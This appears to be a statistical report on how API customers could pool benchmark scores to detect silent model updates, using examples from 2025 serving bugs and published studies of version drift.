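On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

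The misrouting was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Two customers using the same model on the same day could therefore get different results, and neither could tell which servers had handled their requests.

The other two bugs came from deployments on 25 and 26 August and did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. One occasionally made the model produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other could exclude the most probable next token from selection. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It suspected the same bug in Opus 3 and rolled back the code there on 12 September.

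The routing fix also spread in stages. Anthropic deployed it on 4 September and completed the rollout to its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but had not yet completed it on Bedrock when the company published its account. Anthropic says its engineers normally deploy changes to small "canary" groups first, so some staggering is routine.

A pooled test would probably have missed the start of the routing bug, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted answer was wrong, a model with an 80% pass rate would have lost only 0.64 percentage points. For 100 customers with 200 equally hard items each, that gives a standardised shift Δ of at most 2.3, while the ratio test needs a Δ of about 20 for 80% power.

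These accounts come from a single provider and describe only cases that went badly enough to need an explanation, so they probably make updates look messier than they usually are. But they do show that a change can vary by product, platform, chip and even server.

### Limits that affect only some uses

A change can also apply to every customer but affect only a few. Fable 5's system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling users when this happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

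After researchers protested, Anthropic decided to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

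A pooled test would have been very unlikely to find the hidden limits. Suppose they affected 3 of 10,000 customers (0.03%) and each lost 50 points. The average would fall by 0.015 points, and with noise of 2.83 points per customer, Δ would be only 0.5. The limits were also in place from the model's release, so no customer had earlier Fable 5 scores to compare against. The test could at most have detected the later switch to visible limits.

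### How a gradual rollout affects the ratio

No published work seems to have calculated how a gradual rollout affects the ratio statistic R, but the effect follows from R's definition. Let G_r be the share of the total shift that has occurred by run r. If every customer's score shifts by the same amount, G_r is the share of customers who have moved. In the random change-point model, it approaches the probability that a customer's change comes before run r as the number of customers grows.

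R depends only on the summed series, which is now the sum of a constant, G_r times the total shift, and noise. Relative to the total shift, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/Δ, which shrinks as more customers join. R therefore approaches the value the formula gives for G_1, …, G_T alone. The exception is when G_r is constant over the late stretch of some split, because the denominator at that split then contains only noise.

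Suppose there are ten runs and a fifth of the customers move before each of the last five. The sequence, counted in fifths, is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The numerator is zero for splits up to t = 5, and the later splits give these values.

| Split t | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 2.14 | 1 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

At t = 8, the early stretch has an average of 0.75, so the running sum is 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 away from zero after the fifth run. The last two values are 4 and 5, so half the gap between them is 0.5. R therefore approaches 3.75 / 0.5 = 7.5, far below the critical value of about 42. As more customers join, the test eventually stops detecting the shift, however large it is.

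With fewer customers, noise can still make the last two totals nearly equal and produce a large R by chance. For independent normal readings, the test's power to detect the gradual change peaks at about 9% when Δ is near 7. At a Δ of 20, the test would detect a sudden change after the fifth run 80% of the time but the gradual one only about 1% of the time, which is below its 5% false-alarm rate.

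If the rollout finishes one run earlier, with a quarter of the customers moving before each of runs 6 to 9, R instead grows without bound as customers join. The last two runs then have the same expected level, so the denominator at t = 8 contains only noise, while the numerator contains a shift of 0.94Δ. A sudden change after the fifth run would contribute 1.88Δ, so the gradual rollout needs twice the Δ for 80% power, about 41 instead of 20.

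The ratio test therefore allows the change date to differ between customers, as long as the last two runs are at the same level and the runs before them are not all at the same level. For a sudden change, this is the usual condition τ ≤ T − 3.

The last two runs must be at least nearly level. Suppose most customers move after the fifth run and the remaining share p moves just before the tenth. R then approaches 3.75(1 − p)/p, which is below 42 if p exceeds about 8%. A small group of late movers can therefore prevent the test from detecting a change that affected everyone else weeks earlier.

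If the numerator and denominator are swapped, the statistic needs a flat stretch at the start instead. In the example with five equal steps, the series is flat over the first five runs, so the swapped statistic grows without bound. Customers cannot control how a rollout ends, which is another reason to prefer the swapped statistic for silent updates.

### Partial rollouts and rollbacks

The same method works for other rollout patterns. The next table compares the values that R and the largest two-sample t statistic approach as the number of customers grows. The critical value of the largest t statistic for ten independent runs is about 3.8.

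| Pattern | Share moved in runs 1 to 10 | R | Largest t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone moves after run 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No limit | No limit |
| Five equal steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Four equal steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 | No limit | 7.1 |
| Half move after run 5, half after run 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
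| Everyone moves after run 5, rollback after run 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | No limit | 2.4 |
| Everyone moves after run 5, rollback after run 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The largest t can detect the gradual rollouts whether or not they finish before the last run. No single split perfectly fits a change that happens in several steps, and the misfit adds to the estimate of the noise. This gives the largest t a finite limit, but one well above the critical value.

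The ratio test works better than the largest t when a provider reverses an update after the eighth run. At its last split, R compares the movement within the first eight runs with the gap between the last two. This comparison is the same whether those two runs stay at the new level or return to the old one, so R detects a reversed update with the same power as a permanent one. The largest t approaches 2.4 and cannot detect the reversed update, however many customers take part.

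Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that single-change tests can easily miss this pattern, in which the level changes and then returns to its original value. They recommend tests that allow for several changes, but the theory behind those tests assumes long series. With ten runs, an auditor could estimate the noise from repeated items and use an ordinary CUSUM. Without noise, its peak is 1.5Δ for this rollback and 2.5Δ for a permanent change, so it has less power against the rollback but still works.

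If a provider stops a rollout halfway, R still grows with the number of customers, but Δ is half as large. In any test that uses only the summed series, the total drops by the same amount whether the provider moves half of its customers completely or sends half of every customer's requests to the new model. Splitting by request has the advantage that all customers change at once, although each customer's score shifts only half as much.

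### Pinned snapshots and different test days

Customers who pin a snapshot by requesting it by name stay on it when an alias moves. If 30 of 100 customers pin a snapshot, pooling all 100 gives 70% of the Δ they would give if they all moved. Leaving out the 30 raises this to 84%, because they add noise but no shift.

Pinned customers cause a bigger problem if they switch models later, each at a different time, for instance because the provider is about to retire their snapshot. If more than about 8% of customers switch just before the last run, they can keep R from detecting an earlier change, as described above. The auditor should record which model name each customer requested in every run and analyse planned switches separately from silent updates.

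An update can also appear in different weeks for customers who test on different days. If an update arrives on the Wednesday of week 6, and half the customers test on Mondays and half on Thursdays, the average in week 6 is halfway between the old and new levels. This lowers R's numerator by 17%, so the Δ needed for 80% power rises from 20 to about 24. The increase is small unless the mixed week is one of the last two.

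The loss is much worse if the auditor aligns customers' series by run number instead of date, because customers who started in different weeks would then appear to change at different times even if the update reached them all at once.

### Estimating the change date

R can indicate that something changed but not when. The usual way to date a common change in panel data is an estimator that Bai proposed in 2010. Write S_i(t) for the sum of customer i's first t scores. According to Horváth, Hušková and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation of the Time of Change in Panel Data*, Bai's estimate is the t from 1 to T − 1 that maximises

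Σ_i [S_i(t) − (t/T)S_i(T)]² / (t(T − t)).

The expression in square brackets is customer i's running sum of deviations from the average. Bai's estimator squares this sum for each customer and then adds the squares, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. The estimate is the split that minimizes the total squared deviation of scores from each customer's averages before and after it. It is also the maximum likelihood estimate if the customers are independent and their scores are normal with equal variance.

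Running sums are noisier in the middle of a series, and dividing by t(T − t) corrects for this. With independent readings, noise then adds the same amount to the expected value at every t, σ²/T per customer, while a common shift adds the most at the true date. Suppose 200 customers, each with a noise level of 4 points, all drop by 3 points after the fifth of ten runs. The value at the true date is then on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the values at neighbouring dates, so the estimate is almost always right.

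Horváth and colleagues study a version without this division. For a fixed number of runs, their conditions require larger shifts but allow more kinds of dependence. *Panel data segmentation under finite time horizon* (Torgovitski, 2015) shows that, as more customers join, the date estimated by each version approaches the peak of a fixed curve. Without the division, the curve can peak at the wrong date. For independent noise and a change after the eighth of ten runs, the paper's formula puts the peak at the wrong date if every customer's shift is less than 0.91σ, or about 3.7 points when σ is 4.

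Autocorrelation causes a similar error in Bai's estimator, because t(T − t) no longer matches the variance of the running sum at each t. Torgovitski proposes dividing by the actual variance instead, which an auditor has to estimate from runs in which nothing changed.

Bai's estimator always returns a date, even if there was no change. When there was no change and the noise is independent, Torgovitski's curve is flat, so the estimated date is random. In the version without the division, the estimated date approaches the middle of the series. An auditor who used either version without a test could easily report an update that never happened.

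### Estimators that can return "no change"

Peštová and Pešta's estimator D(t) can also return "no change", but it works reliably for a change halfway through ten runs only if the average squared shift m exceeds 2.8σ².

*Change Point Estimation in Panel Data without Boundary Issue* (2017) adds the squared deviations of the late stretch, divided by (T − t)², to D(t). This makes it possible to find a change right after the first run or just before the last. But for a change halfway through ten runs, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 9.2σ², more than three times the previous one.

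The simulations fit this threshold. In one of them, the shifts were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and σ was 0.2. When only a quarter of the customers shifted, m was 8.3σ², just below the threshold, and the estimator did poorly, but it did better when half or more shifted. For a change after the first run, the calculated threshold is much lower, about σ².

Pešta, Peštová and Maciak (2020), in *Changepoint estimation for dependent and non-stationary panels*, estimate the time of the change differently. For each possible time t, they average the squared differences between every reading up to t and every later one, then add up these averages across customers. For "no change", they average the squared differences between all pairs of readings and multiply by T/(T − 1). The estimate is the time t, or "no change", with the largest value.

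With independent readings, noise contributes 2σ² per customer to every possible date and 2σ² × T/(T − 1) to "no change". The factor T/(T − 1) gives "no change" a small advantage that a real shift must exceed. For a change halfway through ten runs, the estimator's consistency condition requires an average squared shift above 0.58σ². The simulations used average squared shifts of up to 33σ², so they provide little evidence of how the estimator performs near this threshold.

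The next table applies these results to customers with a noise level of 4 points. The second column gives the smallest common fall after the fifth of ten runs that each estimator can date reliably, given enough customers. The third column shows what each estimator returns when a large shift reaches another fifth of the customers before each of the last five runs.

| Estimator | Smallest fall | Date for a gradual rollout |
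| --- | --- | --- |
| Bai | Any size | Run 6 |
| D(t) | 6.7 points | Run 5 |
| 2017 estimator | 12.1 points | Run 9 |
| 2020 estimator | 3.1 points | Run 9 |

In the gradual rollout, a fifth of the customers had their last run on the old model at each of runs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. D(t) returns run 5, and the 2017 and 2020 estimators return run 9. Bai's estimator returns run 6, although the middle customer changed after run 7. Adding customers does not bring these estimates closer together, because each estimator approaches its own fixed value. A large disagreement between them is therefore a warning that the customers may not share a common change date.

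If most customers change together and a smaller group changes much later, Bai's estimator tends to return the larger group's date. Casini and Perron describe a similar result for long series with several changes, where fitting a single change finds the one that explains the most variation and fitting another finds the next.

A plot of the average score across customers over time is often more informative than a single estimated change date. If every customer's score shifts by about the same amount, the plot traces the rollout, and an auditor can see whether the average fell in one step or several.

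### Grouping customers by region, tier or platform

If a provider updates one region or platform at a time, an auditor can analyse each separately, because customers within a group may share a change date even if the whole panel does not. In September 2025, the obvious groups would have been Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, each divided further by model because the bugs ended on different dates for different models.

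Grouping customers by platform can increase power when an update reaches only one platform. If 50 of 100 customers use the affected platform and those 50 all lose the same amount, testing them alone gives a Δ 41% higher than testing all 100.

The drawback of testing groups separately is that each group is smaller than the full panel, and more tests raise the chance of a false alarm. With five equal groups, Δ in each is the full panel's Δ divided by √5. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor can allow each group 1%. For a change near the middle of ten runs, 80% power then requires a Δ within the group of about 4 with the largest t and about 100 with R. If all customers had changed together, these would correspond to full-panel values of about 9 and 220.

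The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the scores. An auditor who instead searches through many combinations of region, tier and platform will eventually find one whose scores fell by chance. Some groupings are also hidden from customers, who know which platform they use and what they pay but can't tell whether they are in a canary group or which servers handle their requests.

If the provider publishes a rollout calendar, the auditor can line up the groups by their update dates, for example by taking the five runs before and after each date. The groups then share a common change time, and a single test can use all customers. The dates must not come from the scores, because lining up each group at its largest apparent drop would create a common drop even if nothing had changed.

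Casini and Perron describe two econometric methods for this problem. Oka and Perron's method tests whether several series changed at the same time, while Qu and Perron's is for changes that follow each other closely in a known order. The second would suit a provider that always updates its regions in the same sequence. However, the theory for both methods assumes long series, so an auditor with ten weekly readings could not rely on their usual critical values.

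## Whether the change moves all customers in the same direction

Suppose a silent update reaches 100 customers at the same time, and 60 of them gain 2 points while 40 lose 3. The gains and losses both total 120 points, so the average score does not change and the ratio statistic R behaves as it would without an update. Increasing the number of customers to 10,000 with the same split would not help, because the standardised shift Δ would still be zero.

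The null hypothesis of Peštová and Pešta is that no customer's level changed. But R depends only on the sum of the shifts, so a value of R below the critical value is no evidence that every customer was unaffected.

Partial cancellation also lowers the tests' power. If 60% of customers gain 2 points and 40% lose 2, the average score rises by only 0.4 points. With the running example's noise of 2.83 points per score, the largest t would need about 450 customers for 80% power, and the ratio test would need about 20,000.

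Extra customers don't help if the direction of each customer's change is random. Suppose each customer independently has a 60% chance of gaining 2 points and a 40% chance of losing 3. The total change then grows no faster than the noise, so Δ is typically about 0.9 however many customers take part.

A common change can also move series in different directions in economic panels. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (Bai, 2010) gives the example of an oil price shock, whose effect on a country's growth depends on whether the country imports or exports oil.

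### How updates have moved different scores

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while its answers to questions that require combining several facts improved. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while its answers to the multi-fact questions got worse.

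The measured accuracy also depended on which numbers were tested. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. A customer who tested only composite numbers would have recorded a nearly perfect score in June, while one who tested only primes would have recorded a score near zero.

More recent evidence shows that the direction can depend on the prompt, even when the task and the data are the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how often models matched a human assessor when grading a passage's relevance to a search query. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives the grade directly, while with EXAM it checks how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the grade is derived from that. On passages from 2019, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5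 Mini lowered the match rate from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM.

Their data cover eleven steps between successive versions in four commercial model lines. Match rates for the two prompts moved in opposite directions in five of the eleven steps on the 2019 passages and in three on the 2020 passages. Two of these steps are Google's redirections of 8 October 2026. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

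| Prompt and passages | Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UMBRELA, 2019 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| UMBRELA, 2020 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| EXAM, 2019 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| EXAM, 2020 | +5.7 | −1.4 |
| Average | +1.1 | −0.1 |

Most of these changes are too large to be noise, since repeated runs of the same Gemini model on the 2019 passages had a standard deviation below 0.1 points. If customers were spread evenly over the four tests, the second redirection would have barely changed their average score, but the first would have changed it more.

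*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked 60 requirements, such as mentioning visa rules in travel advice, across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved after an update, but 22.9% got worse. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. Two customers with the same task could therefore move in opposite directions because only one had stated its requirements in the prompt.

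Even customers with identical prompts can see their scores move in different directions if they test different items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", items that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the older versions solved 121 to 296 of the analyzed problems, and each newer version failed 17 to 40 of those.

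Suppose an update breaks 5% of all items and repairs another 5%. The average score across customers does not change, but customers with 200 randomly chosen items each see lasting shifts with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Some gain and others lose only because of which items they have.

These studies all compared named versions, and a silent update may change the model less than a new version does. Whether it moves all customers' scores in the same direction probably depends on its cause. A serving fault that corrupts some answers should lower nearly every score, whereas new weights or an edited system prompt can help some customers and hurt others. The summed series is therefore better suited to detecting faults than retraining.

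### Squaring each customer's change

Opposite shifts no longer cancel if the auditor squares each customer's change before adding. In the opening example, suppose the auditor knows that the update comes after the fifth of ten runs. For each customer, the auditor subtracts the average of the first five scores from the average of the last five. The noise in this difference has variance 8 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 3.2, where 8 is the variance of one score.

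If nothing changed, the 100 squared differences add up to 320 on average, with a standard deviation of 45. The squared shifts average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, so the update adds 600 to the total and puts it about 13 standard deviations above its null mean. (These figures, like the others for API customers here, are calculations from the running example, since no published work seems to have tried squared pooling on model evaluations.)

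Squaring reduces power when all customers move in the same direction. If every score falls by one point, the average moves by 5.6 of its standard deviations, but the sum of squares moves by only 2.2. A 5% test on the sum of squares would detect the drop about 63% of the time, while a test on the average would almost always detect it. Detecting a common shift half as large takes four times as many customers with the average and sixteen times as many with the sum of squares.

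*A CUSUM test for panel mean change detection* (Shin and Hwang, 2017) reports the same trade-off for CUSUM tests. The summed version has more power when the average shift is well away from zero, and the squared version when the shifts nearly cancel. An auditor who doesn't know which case to expect can run both tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

The second drawback is that the null mean of 320 depends on the noise variance, a dependence the ratio test was designed to avoid. If the auditor's estimate of the variance is 14% too low, the total appears one standard deviation too high. With 10,000 customers, an error of 1.4% has the same effect.

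But the same customers provide a good estimate of the variance. The auditor can measure how much scores fluctuate around each customer's own average before and after the split, and pool the result over all customers as s². The statistic

F = [Σ_i D_i² / (0.4N)] / s²,

where D_i is customer i's before-and-after difference, does not depend on σ. It is the F statistic from the analysis of variance. With no change, it averages about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the example it averages about 2.9, which is still more than 12 standard deviations higher. With 800 degrees of freedom, s² is very unlikely to be close to zero, unlike the denominator of R.

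Autocorrelation is a much bigger problem for F than for R. If neighbouring runs have a correlation of 0.3, F averages 1.76 when nothing has changed, and a test that assumes independent runs would almost always raise a false alarm.

### Squared tests for an unknown date

The standard squared test dates from 2012. Horváth and Hušková, in *Change–point detection in panel data*, derive it from a likelihood argument. Write C_i(t) for customer i's running sum of deviations after run t. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the largest absolute value of

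V(t) = (1/√N) Σ_i [C_i(t)²/(Tσ_i²) − t(T − t)/T²]

over all t is too large. The second term in the brackets is what noise alone contributes on average, so V(t) stays near zero unless some customers shifted.

The theory requires √N/T to approach zero. For 100 customers with ten runs, the ratio equals 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 weekly runs, or almost two years. Dürre and Fried explain that adding customers can hurt because each customer's term is scaled only approximately, and with enough customers the small errors add up. For example, a variance estimate that divides by T instead of T − 1 is 10% too low with ten runs. In the middle of the series, this error raises V by about 0.8 standard deviations with 100 customers and by 2.6 with 1,000.

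Pretorius and Roodt (2025), in *A Weighted Regression Approach to Break-Point Detection in Panel Data*, use regression to estimate the noise level from the series' squared CUSUMs. Their simulations fit this problem well because the shifts were spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 standard deviations and so cancelled out on average. When half of 100 series shifted and the noise was independent, one version of their test detected the change in 19% of cases with 50 readings, 66% with 100 and 99% with 200.

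There is also a squared test whose theory keeps T fixed while N grows. Antoch, Hanousek and colleagues (2018), in *Structural breaks in panel data*, assume that each customer's errors are uncorrelated over time and estimate a variance for each customer. They get critical values by applying a wild bootstrap to the customers' squared terms. Their simulations use at least 50 readings, so they don't show how the test performs with ten.

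The statistic can also be centred without using the variance. In *Detecting common breaks in the means of high dimensional cross-dependent panels*, Horváth, Liu and colleagues (2022) subtract each customer's squared CUSUM at a second, fixed split, rescaled so that the noise cancels on average. They compare this to ratio-type statistics. For series of fewer than 100 readings, they suggest placing the second split 30% or 70% of the way through.

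In the opening example, with the second split after run 3, the update would move this statistic by about 7 standard deviations instead of 13, partly because the subtraction also removes 43% of the shift's contribution. The theory requires both N and T to grow, but allows any relationship between them.

### When only a few customers are affected

An update that harms only a few customers is hard to detect in any total across customers. The next table assumes that five customers each lose 10 points and the others are unaffected. It shows how many standard deviations the update moves each measure if the auditor knows the date of the update.

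| Customers in the panel | Average of all scores | Sum of squares | One affected customer | Threshold for one customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.8 | 11 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

The last column is the threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% when the auditor tests every customer separately. It rises slowly with the number of customers, so with 10,000 customers the individual tests still detect the update easily, while both totals miss it.

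Squaring keeps shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out, but the test still detects a change less often when fewer panels shift. In simulations of the test by Antoch and colleagues, 500 panels had 50 readings each, and the shift was a quarter of a standard deviation. *O detekci změn v panelových datech* (Hušková, Antoch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the test detected the change in 94% of cases when half of the panels shifted. Antoch and colleagues report only 39% when a quarter did.

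The auditor rarely knows in advance whether an update affects five customers or all of them. The double CUSUM of Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, lets the data decide how many to pool. At each split, it divides every customer's CUSUM by its noise scale, takes absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest, Z_(1) ≥ … ≥ Z_(N). For every m from 1 to N, it then compares the m largest with the rest:

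D(m) = √(m(2N − m)/(2N)) × [(Z_(1) + … + Z_(m))/m − (Z_(m+1) + … + Z_(N))/(2N − m)].

The test statistic is the largest D(m) over all m and all splits. Cho also allows powers other than the square root. The formula uses 2N instead of N, as if the panel contained another N customers known to be unaffected. With N, the scaling factor would shrink once more than half of the customers had changed, which would penalise widespread updates.

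If five of 100 customers lose 10 points, their Z values are about 5.6 at the true split, and the other customers' values average 0.8. D(m) then peaks at 11.5, at about m = 5, while noise alone gives a maximum of about 7.

Cho's test allows customers to depend on one another and takes its critical value from a bootstrap, but it needs each customer's noise scale. Its critical values also may not be reliable for ten runs, because the theory assumes that T grows and the paper tries the test only on longer series. The illustration uses 250 series of 100 readings, and the application uses a year of share returns.

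Tests that are good at finding a few affected customers also react to a single customer's mistakes. If one customer's test software breaks and its score drops by 50 points, the sum of squares rises by 2,500, or 55 standard deviations. The null hypothesis is then false because that customer's level changed, even though the model did not. Before blaming the provider, the auditor should check which customers produced the result and look for a second group with similar tests.

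### Grouping customers and fixing signs in advance

If the auditor can predict which customers will move together, summing within those groups keeps most of the power that squaring loses. In the opening example, suppose that the 60 customers who gain all use the model for one task and the 40 who lose use it for another. When the groups are tested separately, Δ is 5.5 for the first and 6.7 for the second. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for each group, the largest t would almost always detect both shifts, while the ratio test would detect at least one only about 28% of the time.

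The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that grouping by task alone is too coarse, because their two prompts served the same task. The auditor should also group by type of prompt.

Another option is to keep one group but subtract the scores of customers who are likely to move the other way. If all the signs are right in the example, the average shift becomes 2.4 points and Δ is 8.5. If 75% are right in each group, Δ is 4.2, which is still enough for the largest t. If only half are right, the shift disappears again. For independent customers, the ideal weight is each customer's shift divided by its noise variance, a result Cho attributes to Aston and Kirch.

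An earlier public update could suggest the sign of each customer's change, although the next update may have different effects. Taking the signs from the scores under test would invalidate the test. If nothing has changed and the auditor makes every customer's before-and-after difference positive, the average difference is 1.4 points, which looks like eight standard deviations.

Splitting the items avoids this problem. The auditor uses half of each customer's items to see whether the customer's score rose or fell between the first five runs and the last five, and applies that sign to the scores from the other half. When nothing has changed, the signs are unrelated to the noise in the other half, provided that no disturbance affected a customer's whole run. In the example, the signed scores shift by 1.6 points on average and Δ is about 4. The auditor can then use the largest t without knowing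 the variance.

This works if a customer's prompt or task determines the direction of the shift, because both halves then move the same way. It fails if the shift comes from scattered items that happened to flip.

### Measuring distance from past answers

When an update scatters flips in both directions, the auditor can count how often the model's answers differ from its earlier ones instead of measuring accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this share the mismatch. Answers that become wrong and answers that become right both raise it, so customers' shifts usually have the same sign and add up instead of canceling. On a task that involved counting a special kind of number, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2% between March and June 2023, but 77.2% of its answers changed.

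Each customer stores the results of one reference run and, for every later run, records the share of items whose results differ from the reference. The series must exclude the reference run itself, because its mismatch is zero by definition and would look like a change.

Suppose an unchanged model differs from the reference on 5% of items, and an update then breaks 5% of items and repairs another 5%. The customers' average accuracy would stay the same, but the mismatch with the reference would rise to about 14%. For 100 customers with 200 items each, Δ is about 58, and even the ratio test would detect the update about 98% of the time.

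An update won't necessarily raise the mismatch for every customer. If it makes the model less random, it can bring the answers closer to the reference and lower the mismatch. The comparison also has to ignore harmless differences in wording, which is why Chen and colleagues compared extracted answers instead of full responses. Tests of the model's output distribution compare the outputs more directly. Customers can't tell from a higher mismatch whether the new answers are better or worse, so they still need their accuracy scores to decide whether to complain.

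## Whether customers' scores are independent

Customers' scores can move together because of a silent update or a common shock. A silent update moves many scores at one date and leaves them at a new level, which is the change the test is meant to detect. A common shock, such as an overloaded server or a fault in a shared grading program, is noise that moves many scores at the same time without any update. Unlike sampling noise, it does not average out as more customers join.

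The correlation between customers' scores does not distinguish an update from a common shock. In the earlier example, 100 customers have 200 equally hard items each, a pass rate of 80% and ten weekly runs. If an update takes one point off every score after the fifth run, any two customers' series have a correlation of about 0.03. The correlation is also about 0.03 if there is no update but a common shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 points moves every score up or down each week. Only the timing differs, because the update causes a single lasting drop, while the shock changes from week to week.

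No published work appears to have measured how strongly API customers' scores move together, so the 0.5-point figure is an assumption. But there is evidence for several ways customers could share noise.

### Server load

The number of requests a server processes together, called the batch size, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their sums, a different order can give a slightly different result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that cuBLAS, a standard matrix library, gave different results from those for a single request at eleven of twelve batch sizes.

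These rounding differences can change a model's answer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with a setting that always selects the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. The first difference was in Feynman's birthplace, which 992 of the 1,000 responses gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

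Customers who test at the same time face similar server loads. If they use different items, this alone should hardly change their average score, because a rounding difference is about as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong. Customers who run the same items with this setting are more likely to have correlated scores, because they reach the same near-ties between tokens. If the batch size resolves those ties the same way for everyone, their errors coincide, and in the extreme case 100 customers provide no more information than one.

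Providers could remove this source of noise, but doing so slows inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fixed order. *LLM-42* (2026) describes deterministic inference as used mostly for debugging and verification. *Detent* (2026) presents a way to run it at close to normal speed, so deterministic inference may become more common.

Load would matter more if providers lowered quality to cope with it. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to quantised models, which would lower many customers' scores at the same time. Anthropic says it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic*, Willison's blog post about the company's 2025 serving bugs. *Agents of Discovery* found that GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend but that its results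 were fairly stable.

Load can also lower scores by slowing responses. Anthropic's engineers suspect that slow responses caused pass rates in their tests to vary with the time of day.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) found larger swings when it tested models with identical settings on four dates about two weeks apart. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 71% and 87% at low reasoning effort and between 89% and 97% at high effort. Some of this variation is sampling noise. The rest could come from silent updates or temporary disturbances, but four readings are too few to tell which.

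### Judges, items and software

A change in a shared judge affects the scores of every customer who uses it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges grade the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge seemed slightly stricter, though this could be chance, and the new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

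For pass/fail items with an 80% pass rate, a third of a standard deviation is about 13 points. If only ten of the 100 customers used such a judge, replacing it would move the overall average by 1.3 points, more than the one-point update in the running example.

A shared judge can also hide an update. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one. If an update makes the model repeat the judge's mistakes, every customer who uses that judge will miss those errors.

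Human graders can drift together too. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Customers who score a model by their users' ratings could therefore see a common decline without any update.

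Customers can use the same public items without sharing noise, because the model normally samples every answer afresh. But if the benchmark's maintainers correct an answer key, the scores of all customers who adopt the correction shift together. Shared items also affect how a detected update should be interpreted. If an update breaks 5% of items and repairs another 5%, customers with the same 200 items all see their scores shift by the same amount, typically about 2 points, whereas customers with different items would see shifts in different directions. With shared items, the test would detect a real update, but the direction of the shift would reflect the choice of items.

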